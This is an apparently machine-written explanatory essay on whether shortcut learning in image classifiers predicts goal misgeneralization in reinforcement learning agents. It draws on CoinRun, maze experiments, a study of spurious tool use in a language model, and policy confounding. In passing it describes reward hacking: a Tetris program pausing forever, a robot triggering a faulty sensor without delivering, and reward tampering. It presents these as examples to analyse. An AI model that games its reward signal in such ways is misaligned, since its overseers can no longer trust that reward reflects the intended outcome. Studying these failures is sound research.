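# How far shortcut learning in classifiers predicts the goals of reinforcement learning agents

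## Shortcuts in classifiers and the question about agents

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning system solves its training task by relying on a feature that stops working when conditions change. Most of the evidence for it comes from classifiers, programs that take in an image or a text and return a label. People who worry about AI safety often cite that evidence to support a claim about reinforcement learning agents, which act in an environment and learn from rewards. They expect such an agent to learn a stand-in for the goal its designers had in mind, much as a classifier learns a stand-in for the object in the picture. It is less obvious than it seems how much the evidence from classifiers shows about agents.

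### The evidence from classifiers

The standard example of shortcut learning is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same example to explain the general problem. Cows mostly stand on grass in the training photographs, so a rule that detects grass gets the label right, and training does not penalise it.

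Ordinary testing doesn't catch shortcuts, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would also have worked on the original arrangement. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot separate these rules, since all of them do well on it. Which rule was learned also depended on the kind of network. A convolutional network, which processes each patch of an image in the same way wherever the patch lies, could not have used the corners.

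The cow pictures are only an illustration. Beery and colleagues took their measurements on images from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on images from ten places in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those places and 41.04% of images from places it had never seen, though the species were the same. When they cropped the images to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error rate still more than doubled in unfamiliar places. Background probably explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it, since differences in lighting and camera angle remain after cropping. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model for recognising wildlife across regions, still uses these images for this kind of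 test, as one of its two datasets.

Underspecification is the condition that lets a shortcut in. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest case is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow roughly exponentially at the rate

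β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D the time for which a person stays infectious. The early data fix that difference and nothing more. To take made-up numbers, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 5. Both fit the first weeks. They disagree about the peak, and D'Amour and colleagues plot a pair of equally good fits whose predicted peaks lie orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where its search happened to start.

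The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team also ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the copies averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, and a copy's ordinary score did little to predict its stress-test score. The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, where the spread was only about twice the spread on ImageNet. Ten models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs also differed more on images from a type of camera absent from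 training than on the standard test. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study in prostate cancer, lists medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction among the fields where researchers have run such tests.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another way classifiers go wrong. Some skin-cancer classifiers use the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the ink is the best predictor in the training data and a model that ignored it would score worse. In cases of underspecification, the intended rule would have scored just as well as the one that training produced. The argument about agents relies on these cases.

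Later surveys have mostly clarified this account. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation with the label as spurious, even if it is perfect, when the feature involved is not relevant to the task as its designer intends it. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as waterbirds tend to be near water. Others come from the sampling, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water. The survey also adds to the explanation of why models take shortcuts. Often the shortcut is easier to learn, but the survey cites work in which the model took a shortcut that was *not* inherently easier, and cases where the intended feature was noisier. Its table lists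 seven earlier surveys covering vision, medical imaging, language and machine learning in general, none of them specifically about agents.

### How an agent learns from reward

A hypothetical warehouse robot starts each training run with a parcel on its tray. Somewhere across the floor is a depot with a sensor at the hatch. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the sensor registers a parcel and 0 at every other moment.

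The *state* is the condition of this little world at a given step: where the robot is, what is on its tray, where the shelves stand. An *action* is a move open to the robot, such as driving forward or putting the parcel down. The *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

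G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, today. (The definitions here follow *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field.)

Nobody tells the robot the correct action, so it has to find out which actions lead to reward by *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions that don't currently look best. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. The robot's experience is *on-policy data* if the policy now being updated generated it. *Off-policy* methods can learn from actions generated by another policy, including a person's demonstrations. A classifier, by contrast, usually learns from a dataset that was collected before training started and doesn't change with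 what the model learns.

Many agents have two trained parts. The *actor* is the policy. In the simplest version, a policy gradient method raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them. The *critic* estimates the value V(s) of a state s, the return that the robot can expect from there. It usually learns by temporal-difference learning: after a step from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the update is

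V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

with η a small step size. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. At first only the states next to the hatch gain value. Their neighbours gain some on later visits, and the estimate spreads backwards across the floor. The actor can then learn from the critic's estimates long before a run ends in a delivery.

The robot's reward is also *sparse*, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. If the route to the depot needs ten correct choices in a row among four directions, a robot that moves at random gets all ten right about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Until the robot reaches the hatch with a parcel, the reward carries no information about which of its moves were good.

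### One reward, three goals

Now suppose that in training the sensor fires only on real deliveries. The *outcome*, the state of the world that the warehouse's operators want, is a delivered parcel. The *signal*, the measurement that determines the reward, is the sensor registering a parcel. The two coincide on every training run, and going to the depot coincides with both as long as the robot keeps its parcel on the tray. A robot therefore earns the same reward in training whether it aims to deliver parcels, fire the sensor or reach the depot.

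Telling these robots apart requires a *distinguishing situation*, one in which their goals call for different behaviour. Suppose the warehouse changes its routine, and runs now start with an empty tray and the parcels on a shelf. The depot-seeking robot steers around every obstacle and arrives at the hatch with nothing. The sensor does not trigger, so the reward is 0. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. The reward still follows the outcome, but the agent has learned a *proxy*, something that accompanied the intended goal in training and no longer does.

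Or suppose somebody replaces the sensor with a cheaper model that fires at any moving object. The robot can park at the hatch, wave its arm and collect a reward of 1 each time while the parcels sit on the shelf. This is usually called *reward hacking*, and here the fault is in the signal, which fires without the intended outcome. More training under the new routine would tend to correct the depot-seeking robot, because its mistake loses reward, but more training makes the arm-waving robot worse, because waving gains reward.

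The literature on shortcuts does not separate flawed rewards from proxies learned under correct rewards. Geirhos and colleagues' leading example from reinforcement learning is a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, which exploited a loophole in the reward. The cow photographs, however, had correct labels, so a classifier that learns to detect grass from them resembles the depot-seeking robot. A classifier trained on wrong labels would resemble the arm-waver. Even many examples of reward hacking are therefore little evidence about whether agents settle on easy proxies when the reward is right. The robot that aims to fire the sensor is an intermediate case. It behaves perfectly with the old sensor and exploits the new one, yet it learned exactly what was rewarded.

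### The argument and its weak joint

Set out in steps, the inference from classifiers to agents runs like this:

1. In training, several different solutions earn the same score, and they come apart elsewhere.
2. Among such solutions, supervised training (training on labelled examples) picks the one that is easiest to learn.
3. Training by reward is similar enough to supervised training for the same preference to operate.
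4. So agents trained by reward will pick the goal that is easiest to learn, whether or not it is the intended one.

The best-known agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) was trained on the video game CoinRun, and it ran to the end of the level and often skipped the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended objective, partly because a proxy may use simpler features, a point for which they cite Geirhos and colleagues. They don't claim to have derived this expectation. They add that a proxy may be *denser* than the intended goal, meaning that it is met more often along the way. This reason doesn't carry over to classifiers trained on ordinary labelled datasets, where every example has its label.

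Premise 1 is in good shape. The warehouse robot satisfies it by construction, and D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they tried.

Premise 2 is weaker than its popularity suggests. Geirhos and colleagues do write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", but they add that what counts as easy depends on the combination of architecture, data, loss function and optimiser. Unless somebody measures ease beforehand, the claim risks being circular, because the easy solution is then whichever one the network learned. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among equally good predictors as arbitrary, and they report 50 networks that differed only in their random seed but behaved differently under stress tests. The two descriptions are compatible up to a point, since all 50 networks did badly on pixelated images but how badly depended on the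 seed. A fair version of premise 2 would be that training tends towards certain solutions, depending on the set-up, but that chance also has a large effect. This makes wrong goals a real possibility for agents, but it doesn't let us predict which goal a given agent will learn.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 3, and four differences between the two kinds of training put it in doubt.

Unlike a classifier, a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data. A set of photographs doesn't change when a classifier starts to rely on grass, but a robot's experience changes with its policy. Early in training, a robot rewarded for delivering parcels to a depot sometimes drops the parcel, arrives without it and gets no reward. Each such run is evidence against the goal "go to the depot". Once the robot becomes skilled, it stops dropping parcels, and those runs disappear from its on-policy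 data. The remaining data makes "go to the depot" hard to distinguish from "deliver the parcel to the depot". Researchers study this effect under the name "policy confounding".

Exploration can have the opposite effect. A classifier cannot request a photograph of a cow on a beach, but the robot can drive to the hatch with an empty tray and see what happens. It may never do so, however, because taking random actions with probability ε produces single odd moves, while a whole trip without the parcel requires a particular odd move (putting it down) followed by a long run of ordinary ones.

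The robot's reward is also sparse. Beery and colleagues' classifier had a label for each training image, whereas the robot may take thousands of steps to receive a single reward of 1, which reinforces whatever behaviour happened to precede it. Designers often respond by adding intermediate rewards, but these are new signals that can diverge from the intended outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a football-playing agent that is rewarded for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

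The last difference is in what gets learned. A classifier that uses grass to identify cows maps an image to a label in one step. A goal such as going to the depot has to guide the robot consistently over hundreds of steps, including around a blocked aisle and from starting points it has never tried. That goal might be represented in the actor or the critic, or the robot might have no goal, only a large stock of reactions that happen to end at the hatch. Readers who think of a goal as one more feature that the policy responds to will find premise 3 easy to accept, but those who think of it as something that organises behaviour towards a result will want evidence about agents, however much there is about classifiers.

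## The view that wrong goals in agents are ordinary shortcuts

Some researchers accept premise 3 more or less as it stands. They think the robot that reaches the depot with an empty tray has made the same mistake as the classifier that looks for grass, and that training on rewards instead of labels changes the details but not the mechanism. There is a good argument for this view, and agents in some experiments fail just as it predicts, but those experiments support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them.

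### Why the reward leaves the goal open

Langosco and colleagues start from underspecification. Just as many rules agree with all the labels in a classifier's training set, many reward functions agree with all the rewards an agent receives in training. When they trained an agent on CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reward for touching the coin" and "reward for reaching the end" fitted the agent's experience equally well.

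Suppose two agents start with the same network and random seed, but one is trained on the coin reward and the other on the end-of-level reward. Both would take the same first action. They would receive the same reward for it, because the two rewards never differ on these levels, so the training algorithm would update both networks identically and their second actions would match too. This would continue throughout training, and the two agents would end with identical weights. No property of the finished agent can therefore depend on which reward its designer had in mind. The argument doesn't require a fixed dataset, because the two agents would generate the same data.

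How the agent behaves when the coin moves then depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" in CoinRun and in one of their mazes if that bias doesn't match the intended behaviour. They compare the problem to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. An observer can't tell two rewards apart if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation observed so far.

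*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) goes further and treats labels and rewards as two kinds of feedback within one framework. With either kind, several functions do well in training, and inductive bias determines which one is learned. The paper counts some image classifiers as examples of goal misgeneralization. A companion post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, describes a case with no reward. Gopher, a language model, was prompted with a few examples of a task that required it to gather information before evaluating an expression, and it went on to ask redundant questions.

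The thought experiment shows that the reward cannot favour the coin over the end of the level, but it doesn't show that the agent will pick the end. If the network were biased towards round yellow objects, both agents would chase coins. Predicting a wrong goal therefore requires knowing the direction of the bias. The view relies on classifier research for this, so it inherits all the weaknesses of premise 2. The two agents also stay identical only while the two rewards agree on every step the agents take, including clumsy early ones. If a robot sometimes drops its parcel on the way to the depot, for example, a reward for delivering the parcel will differ from a reward for reaching the depot.

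### The definition and its two conditions

Langosco and colleagues call the designer's reward R the *intended objective*. They use *behavioural objective* for the reward R′ that a misgeneralizing agent appears to optimise instead. Their definition also requires that the agent gets low reward in the changed conditions. An agent that tampers with its own sensor gets high reward, so it doesn't meet the definition. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which still argues from CoinRun, suggests that reward tampering can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

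"Appears to optimise" needs a test, and Langosco and colleagues offer one. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes through its environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first line sums, over possible goals R, the probability that an agent with that goal would follow the path, weighted by η(R), how plausible the goal was beforehand. The second line does the same for *devices* d, simple policies that react to their input without aiming at anything. If the reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average, the policy has kept its skills but pursues the wrong goal. If p_device is larger, the policy has lost its skills.

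They tried the test on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they had scripted. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that ran straight to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they reached a familiar route. So the test can separate a wrong goal from incompetence in a toy world. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and for the games described below the team watched what the agents did and named a goal that would explain it.

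Langosco and colleagues argue that two conditions are necessary for this failure:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust skills.
2. Some proxy correlates with the intended objective in training and comes apart from it later.

Without the first condition, a diverse enough training environment, the agent tends to memorise sequences of actions, and in new settings it flounders instead of going competently to the wrong place. The second condition follows from the agent's high score in training, because whatever it pursued there must have been correlated with reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, reverse the first condition, giving it as a training environment that is *not* diverse enough. The mistake is easy to make because varied obstacles build the skill that makes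 the failure a competent one, while varying the coin's position would tend to prevent the failure.

The two conditions are not sufficient, since an agent won't necessarily pursue a proxy just because one exists. An agent can train on thousands of varied levels, with the coin at the end of every one, and still learn to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues describe their conditions as quite weak, because almost every real problem calls for diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. If they are right, the conditions do little to predict which agents will fail, since that depends mostly on inductive bias.

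### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of video games with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode, and no other reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin against the wall at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still dealt with the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. They reported the same behaviour in ten training runs with different random seeds. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going. This suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to find the wall, although the critic's value estimates were highest at the wall.

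The team then trained agents on mixtures in which between 0 and 20% of levels had a randomly placed coin. At 2%, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, goal misgeneralization had already dropped a great deal, and it fell further as the share rose. The team also checked how often agents died or got stuck on the training levels, to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a drop in goal misgeneralization.

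Accounts of this sweep tend to leave out a comparison with an agent that can't see the coin. Such an agent would still bump into the coin now and then, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would miss. Their trained agents missed the coin less often than that, even when no training level had a displaced coin, so the coin seems to have influenced them slightly. "Ignores the coin" describes most episodes fairly but slightly overstates what the agents had learned.

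The second experiment modified a Procgen game in which a mouse searches a maze for cheese placed at random. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained mouse still went to that corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, from size 1 (the corner alone) to size 16. The mouse found displaced cheese more often as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The team found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the reward.

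A few misplaced coins had a large effect, while moving the cheese around quite a lot had little. One likely reason is that the coin agent loses more reward when it pursues the wrong goal. An agent that runs past a coin loses the whole reward of 10. A mouse that heads for the corner when the cheese is a few squares away only has to make a detour, and with the team's discount factor of 0.999, ten wasted steps reduce the reward by about 1%. Every maze with a small region therefore penalizes the corner rule only slightly.

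Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated the maze experiment with regions up to size 10 and tried to repair the agent by changing its reward. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed samples of the mouse's behaviour to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location always went together. They then recorded the mouse's runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 compare the runs in pairs, and trained a new reward model on its preferences. They resumed training in the original mazes with the new reward in place of the old one. The mouse generalised better for regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, most clearly at size 4. The new reward didn't help at size 1, as the identical-agents argument would lead us to expect, because a penalty for going to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere has no effect when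 the cheese is always in the corner.

Keys and Chests fits the view less well. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it comes across. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it uses up the key to open the chest. It gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio in the test. The agent then went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes got stuck trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory display in the corner of the screen.

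In Keys and Chests, the proxy never matched the reward perfectly. An agent that only collected keys and never touched a chest would have received no reward in training, so the two goals weren't equally good solutions, unlike "coin" and "end of the level" in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues describe what the agent learned as a mixture: collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent came to favor keys partly because it met them more often than rewards. This is the argument from denser proxies, which doesn't carry over to classifiers. CoinRun and the corner maze are therefore better evidence that wrong goals are ordinary shortcuts, while Keys and Chests suggests that agents have additional ways of going wrong.

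### Language models that search without need

All of these agents learned to play simple games from scratch. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, looked for shortcuts in a language model that had already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning began. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available model, access to web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

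The team added a cue to one half of the training set. In some runs, every factual question carried a phrase that suggested looking something up: a made-up source line naming a web index, a tag reading "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. In other runs, every mathematics problem carried a phrase that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell. None of the cues affected whether the model needed the tool. To measure the shortcut, the team gave the model mathematics problems from outside the training set, each with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched the web.

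The trained model searched on 40.1% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with the web-index line and 0.9% without it. On harder problems, from the same collection as the training examples, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. The other two search cues also had clear effects, between 7.7 and 21.7 percentage points. The cues made almost no difference before training, so reinforcement learning produced their effect.

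The programming cues had almost no effect. To explain this, Yang and colleagues propose that a cue becomes associated with a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool reliably. During training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on mathematics. When the researchers swapped the cues, programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on the mathematics problems produced no shortcut. A strong shortcut therefore appeared only where the model had learned the task and the cue matched the tool. This fits their proposal, but the evidence that learning the task matters comes from one comparison, between factual questions and mathematics, which differ in many other ways. Each condition was also trained only once.

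The team varied how reliably the answer-tag cue appeared with factual questions. The columns on the right show the percentage-point increase in needless searching when the cue was present.

| Share of training examples with the cue that called for search | Harder mathematics problems | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
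| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The shortcut is strong at 80% and above and nearly absent at 70% and below. Yang and colleagues read this as a threshold and leave open whether it holds for other cues or longer training. At 50%, the bottom row of the table, the cue favours neither tool, yet the difference on the harder problems was still 2.1 points, so the small numbers in the lower half of the table are probably just noise. The drop between 80% and 70% is much larger, though it too comes from one run at each level.

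The habit can persist because it barely lowers accuracy. With the web-index line in place, the model searched on 40% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the line. It could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, and the reward didn't penalize the unnecessary search. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. Searching on mathematics problems fell to nearly zero with and without the line, and accuracy on them held up. Yang and colleagues don't give the matching figures for factual questions, where a model that had learned to avoid searching might do worse.

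This repair bears on premise 3 because the extra reward scores every decision, which makes training by reward resemble training on labels much more closely. The repair worked by changing the reward, whereas displacing 2% of the coins worked without changing it. Yang and colleagues' finding is also closer to a classifier's shortcut than to a wrong goal, because the model picks the wrong tool at one step and still usually reaches the right answer. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write that the two failures resemble each other, but that goal misgeneralization concerns shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

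### How many exceptions break a shortcut

If wrong goals are ordinary shortcuts, one might hope to find a common proportion of counterexamples in training that removes a shortcut. Waterbirds, a supervised benchmark, provides a third point for comparison. It consists of composite pictures of birds on backgrounds of land or water, and about 5% of the birds of each kind in its training set appear on the wrong background. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way still do markedly worse on the mismatched birds. Taken at face value, these results show a shortcut largely disappearing with 2% of exceptions in CoinRun, but persisting with 5% in Waterbirds and 20% in tool use.

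These percentages don't show that game-playing agents are easier to correct than classifiers, or that language models are harder, partly because their denominators differ. CoinRun's 2% is a share of all levels, the Waterbirds figure is the share of exceptions within each kind of bird, and the tool study's 20% is a share of the examples that carry the cue. If all 500 factual questions in the tool study carried the cue, 125 mathematics problems with it would lower the correlation to 80%. Those 125 would be 20% of the examples with the cue but 12.5% of all examples.

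Not every exception contradicts the shortcut. A coin at a random spot may lie in the path of an agent that is running to the end. That level rewards both goals equally, so the share of levels that contradicted "move right" was probably below 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal, and they prove that a nearly optimal policy can pursue the proxy when such levels are rare enough.

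The reward lost on each exception differs even more. The pressure on training to abandon a proxy is, very roughly, the share of exceptions multiplied by the reward lost on each. An agent that misses the coin loses all the reward the level had to offer. In the tool study, a needless search loses no reward as long as the answer is right, so a 20% share of exceptions there may exert less pressure than a 2% share in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in levels that distinguish it from the proxy. CoinRun meets that assumption, but the tool study's original reward mostly doesn't. In Waterbirds, the label on a mismatched picture is correct and a wrong answer always adds to the loss, but a large network can reduce that loss by memorising the few mismatched pictures while still relying on the background.

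The amount of training also differs. The CoinRun agents trained for 200 million steps. Yang and colleagues trained their model for 30 updates on 64 questions each, about two passes through the training set, with eight attempts at each question. Their model also had associations from its earlier training, and the results with swapped cues suggest that these mattered. The three results also measure different things: missed coins, extra searches, and errors on the group of pictures classified least accurately.

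A fair comparison would hold the task fixed. One could train the same network twice on the same CoinRun levels with the same displaced coins, once by reward and once on the recorded actions of a player who always goes for the coin. One could then compare how many displaced coins the network needed under each kind of training to learn to go for the coin. Without such a comparison, the sweeps support only the weaker claim that exceptions weaken shortcuts under both kinds of training. This agrees with the classifier evidence, but it does not give designers a number they could apply from one setting to the other.

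### From a planted correlation to an ordinary project

In nearly all of these experiments, somebody planted the correlation. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese into the corner and set the ratio of keys to chests. Yang and colleagues wrote the cues. CoinRun is a partial exception, because the coin stands at the far right in the original game too, but the researchers still chose the test that exposed it. For an agent in an ordinary project to end up acting on a wrong goal, three things have to go wrong:

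- its training leaves the intended goal and some proxy too hard to tell apart;
- the agent learns the proxy;
- it later meets a situation in which the two call for different behaviour.

The experiments arrange the first and third of these, then observe the second. They show that the second can happen reliably in agents with a correct reward. This refutes the claim that a correct reward guarantees a correct goal, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is justified in using CoinRun to refute it. The experiments don't show how often all three happen together in training that wasn't designed to produce them, and Shah and colleagues concede that designed examples are little evidence of how likely the failure is.

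There is some informal evidence of how much rigging the examples needed. In a discussion of *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the paper's authors describes from memory a small grid world in which an agent needs shields against monsters in short training episodes and should switch to collecting apples in longer ones. The team wanted an agent that kept collecting shields. At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters, so they made the monsters faster. At another stage it moved more or less at random. Several other ideas never produced a result clean enough to publish. For instance, the researchers thought a language model used to summarise news might come to value stating facts for its own sake, and would invent some when it summarised an essay that had none. The model did sometimes make things up, but this looked odd rather than purposeful.

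These failed attempts matter because the published examples include only the attempts that worked. Many attempts apparently ended in plain incompetence, which Langosco and colleagues' first condition is meant to rule out. When another participant concluded that competent misgeneralization isn't the default in most situations, the author agreed about the systems of the time but disagreed about future ones, which would be more general and more competent. That exchange took place soon after the 2022 paper, and models have become far more capable since. The concession may well no longer hold, but that wouldn't by itself show how often competent misgeneralization occurs.

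Two of Shah and colleagues' examples arose without any deliberate effort to produce them. In one, an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner kept following when the partner led it wrong. The other was InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which would still explain how to rob a grocery store. Whether the model had learned a wrong goal depends on what the ratings rewarded. Raters were told to put helpfulness first, and InstructGPT's developers guessed that some would have scored such an answer high and others low. If most raters would have preferred a polite refusal, the model had learned the wrong goal from a sound reward signal; otherwise, the signal itself was at fault. The post predicts that this kind of question will get harder as systems grow more complicated, because answering it means reconstructing both the rewards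 actually given and those that other behaviour would have received. CoinRun requires no such reconstruction because the researchers wrote the reward and placed every coin.

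## The view that agents create misleading correlations of their own

In CoinRun, anyone who looked through the training levels could have noticed that the coin was always at the end. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe correlations that no inspection of the environment would reveal. Once an agent settles on one way of doing a task, some observations coincide with reward only because the agent always behaves that way. This effect, called *policy confounding*, removed the dropped parcels from the warehouse robot's experience. If they are right, the problem is worse than the evidence from classifiers suggests, because the shortcuts in that evidence were already in the data, like the grass in photographs of cows, whereas an agent can create shortcuts in an environment that had none.

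### How location replaces the signal in the Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small maze called the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a signal that is either green or purple. It then has to travel to the far end, which has a green goal and a purple goal. It gets +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step, so it has a reason to hurry. The agent observes its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. It can remember past observations, so it has all the information it needs.

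Early in training, the agent wanders. It may see green, drift into the lower half of the maze and end up at either goal. Its location is therefore unrelated to the signal, so an agent that forgot the colour would have to guess.

Once the agent has found the shortest routes, it moves up after a green signal and follows the upper path to the green goal. After a purple signal, it moves down and follows the lower path to the purple goal. The two paths don't overlap, so from the second step on, the agent's location reveals which colour it saw. An agent that forgets the colour after its first move and continues along its current path still earns the full reward every time, so its recent experience includes no run in which forgetting reduced its reward.

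For the test only, Suau and colleagues put an icy patch in the middle of the maze that makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one, or the other way round. An agent that saw green then ends up on the path that, late in training, it took only after seeing purple. If it chooses a goal by location, it will continue to the purple goal and get −1, though it could still pick the right goal if it remembered the signal. The trained agents did much worse with the ice than without it.

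The agent could have taken these detours in the original maze, and early in training it probably did. Suau and colleagues therefore distinguish coping with unfamiliar paths through the same environment, which they call *out-of-trajectory generalization*, from coping with a new environment. Their example is an office robot that fetches coffee by way of a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When something blocks the corridor, the robot takes the longer route to the coffee machine, through the printer room, and comes back with copies.

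To check that the agents ignored the signal, the team gave the policy network its last ten observations twice, the second time with the colour swapped, and compared the action probabilities. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right cell of the maze. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, and the colour mattered only at the starting location. So the agents first learned to use the signal near the end of the maze, as the task requires, and later stopped using it. This doesn't fit the usual explanation of shortcuts, that the network never learns the intended rule because an easier one is available from the start.

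### The definition of policy confounding

The formal account starts from the agent's *representation* Φ(s), the part of the state s that the agent takes into account. A representation is *Markov* if, wherever the agent is in the environment, the representation and the agent's action are enough to determine the reward and predict the next represented state. In the Frozen T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the initial signal and the current location.

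A representation can also be Markov relative to a policy π, meaning it only has to work in the states that π visits and for the actions that π takes. This can be a much weaker requirement. An empty representation is enough for a policy that never moves, and location alone is enough for the optimal policy in the Frozen T-Maze after the first step.

A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state s, action a and next state s′, at least one of these holds:

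R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)

P_π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P_π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand sides are the reward and the transition probability that an observer would find by watching the agent follow π. The *do-operator*, a notation from the study of causation, stands for an intervention that sets the represented variables to the given values. The calculation then covers every state with those values, including states that π never visits.

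Suppose the representation contains only the agent's location, and the agent is at the green goal. If the agent follows the optimal policy, an observer will always see a reward of +1 there, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If somebody puts the agent there instead, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal. The policy confounds the representation because the observed reward can differ from the reward after an intervention. In the warehouse, likewise, a skilled robot that reaches the hatch on its own always earns 1, but a robot that somebody has carried there earns 1 or 0 depending on what is on its tray.

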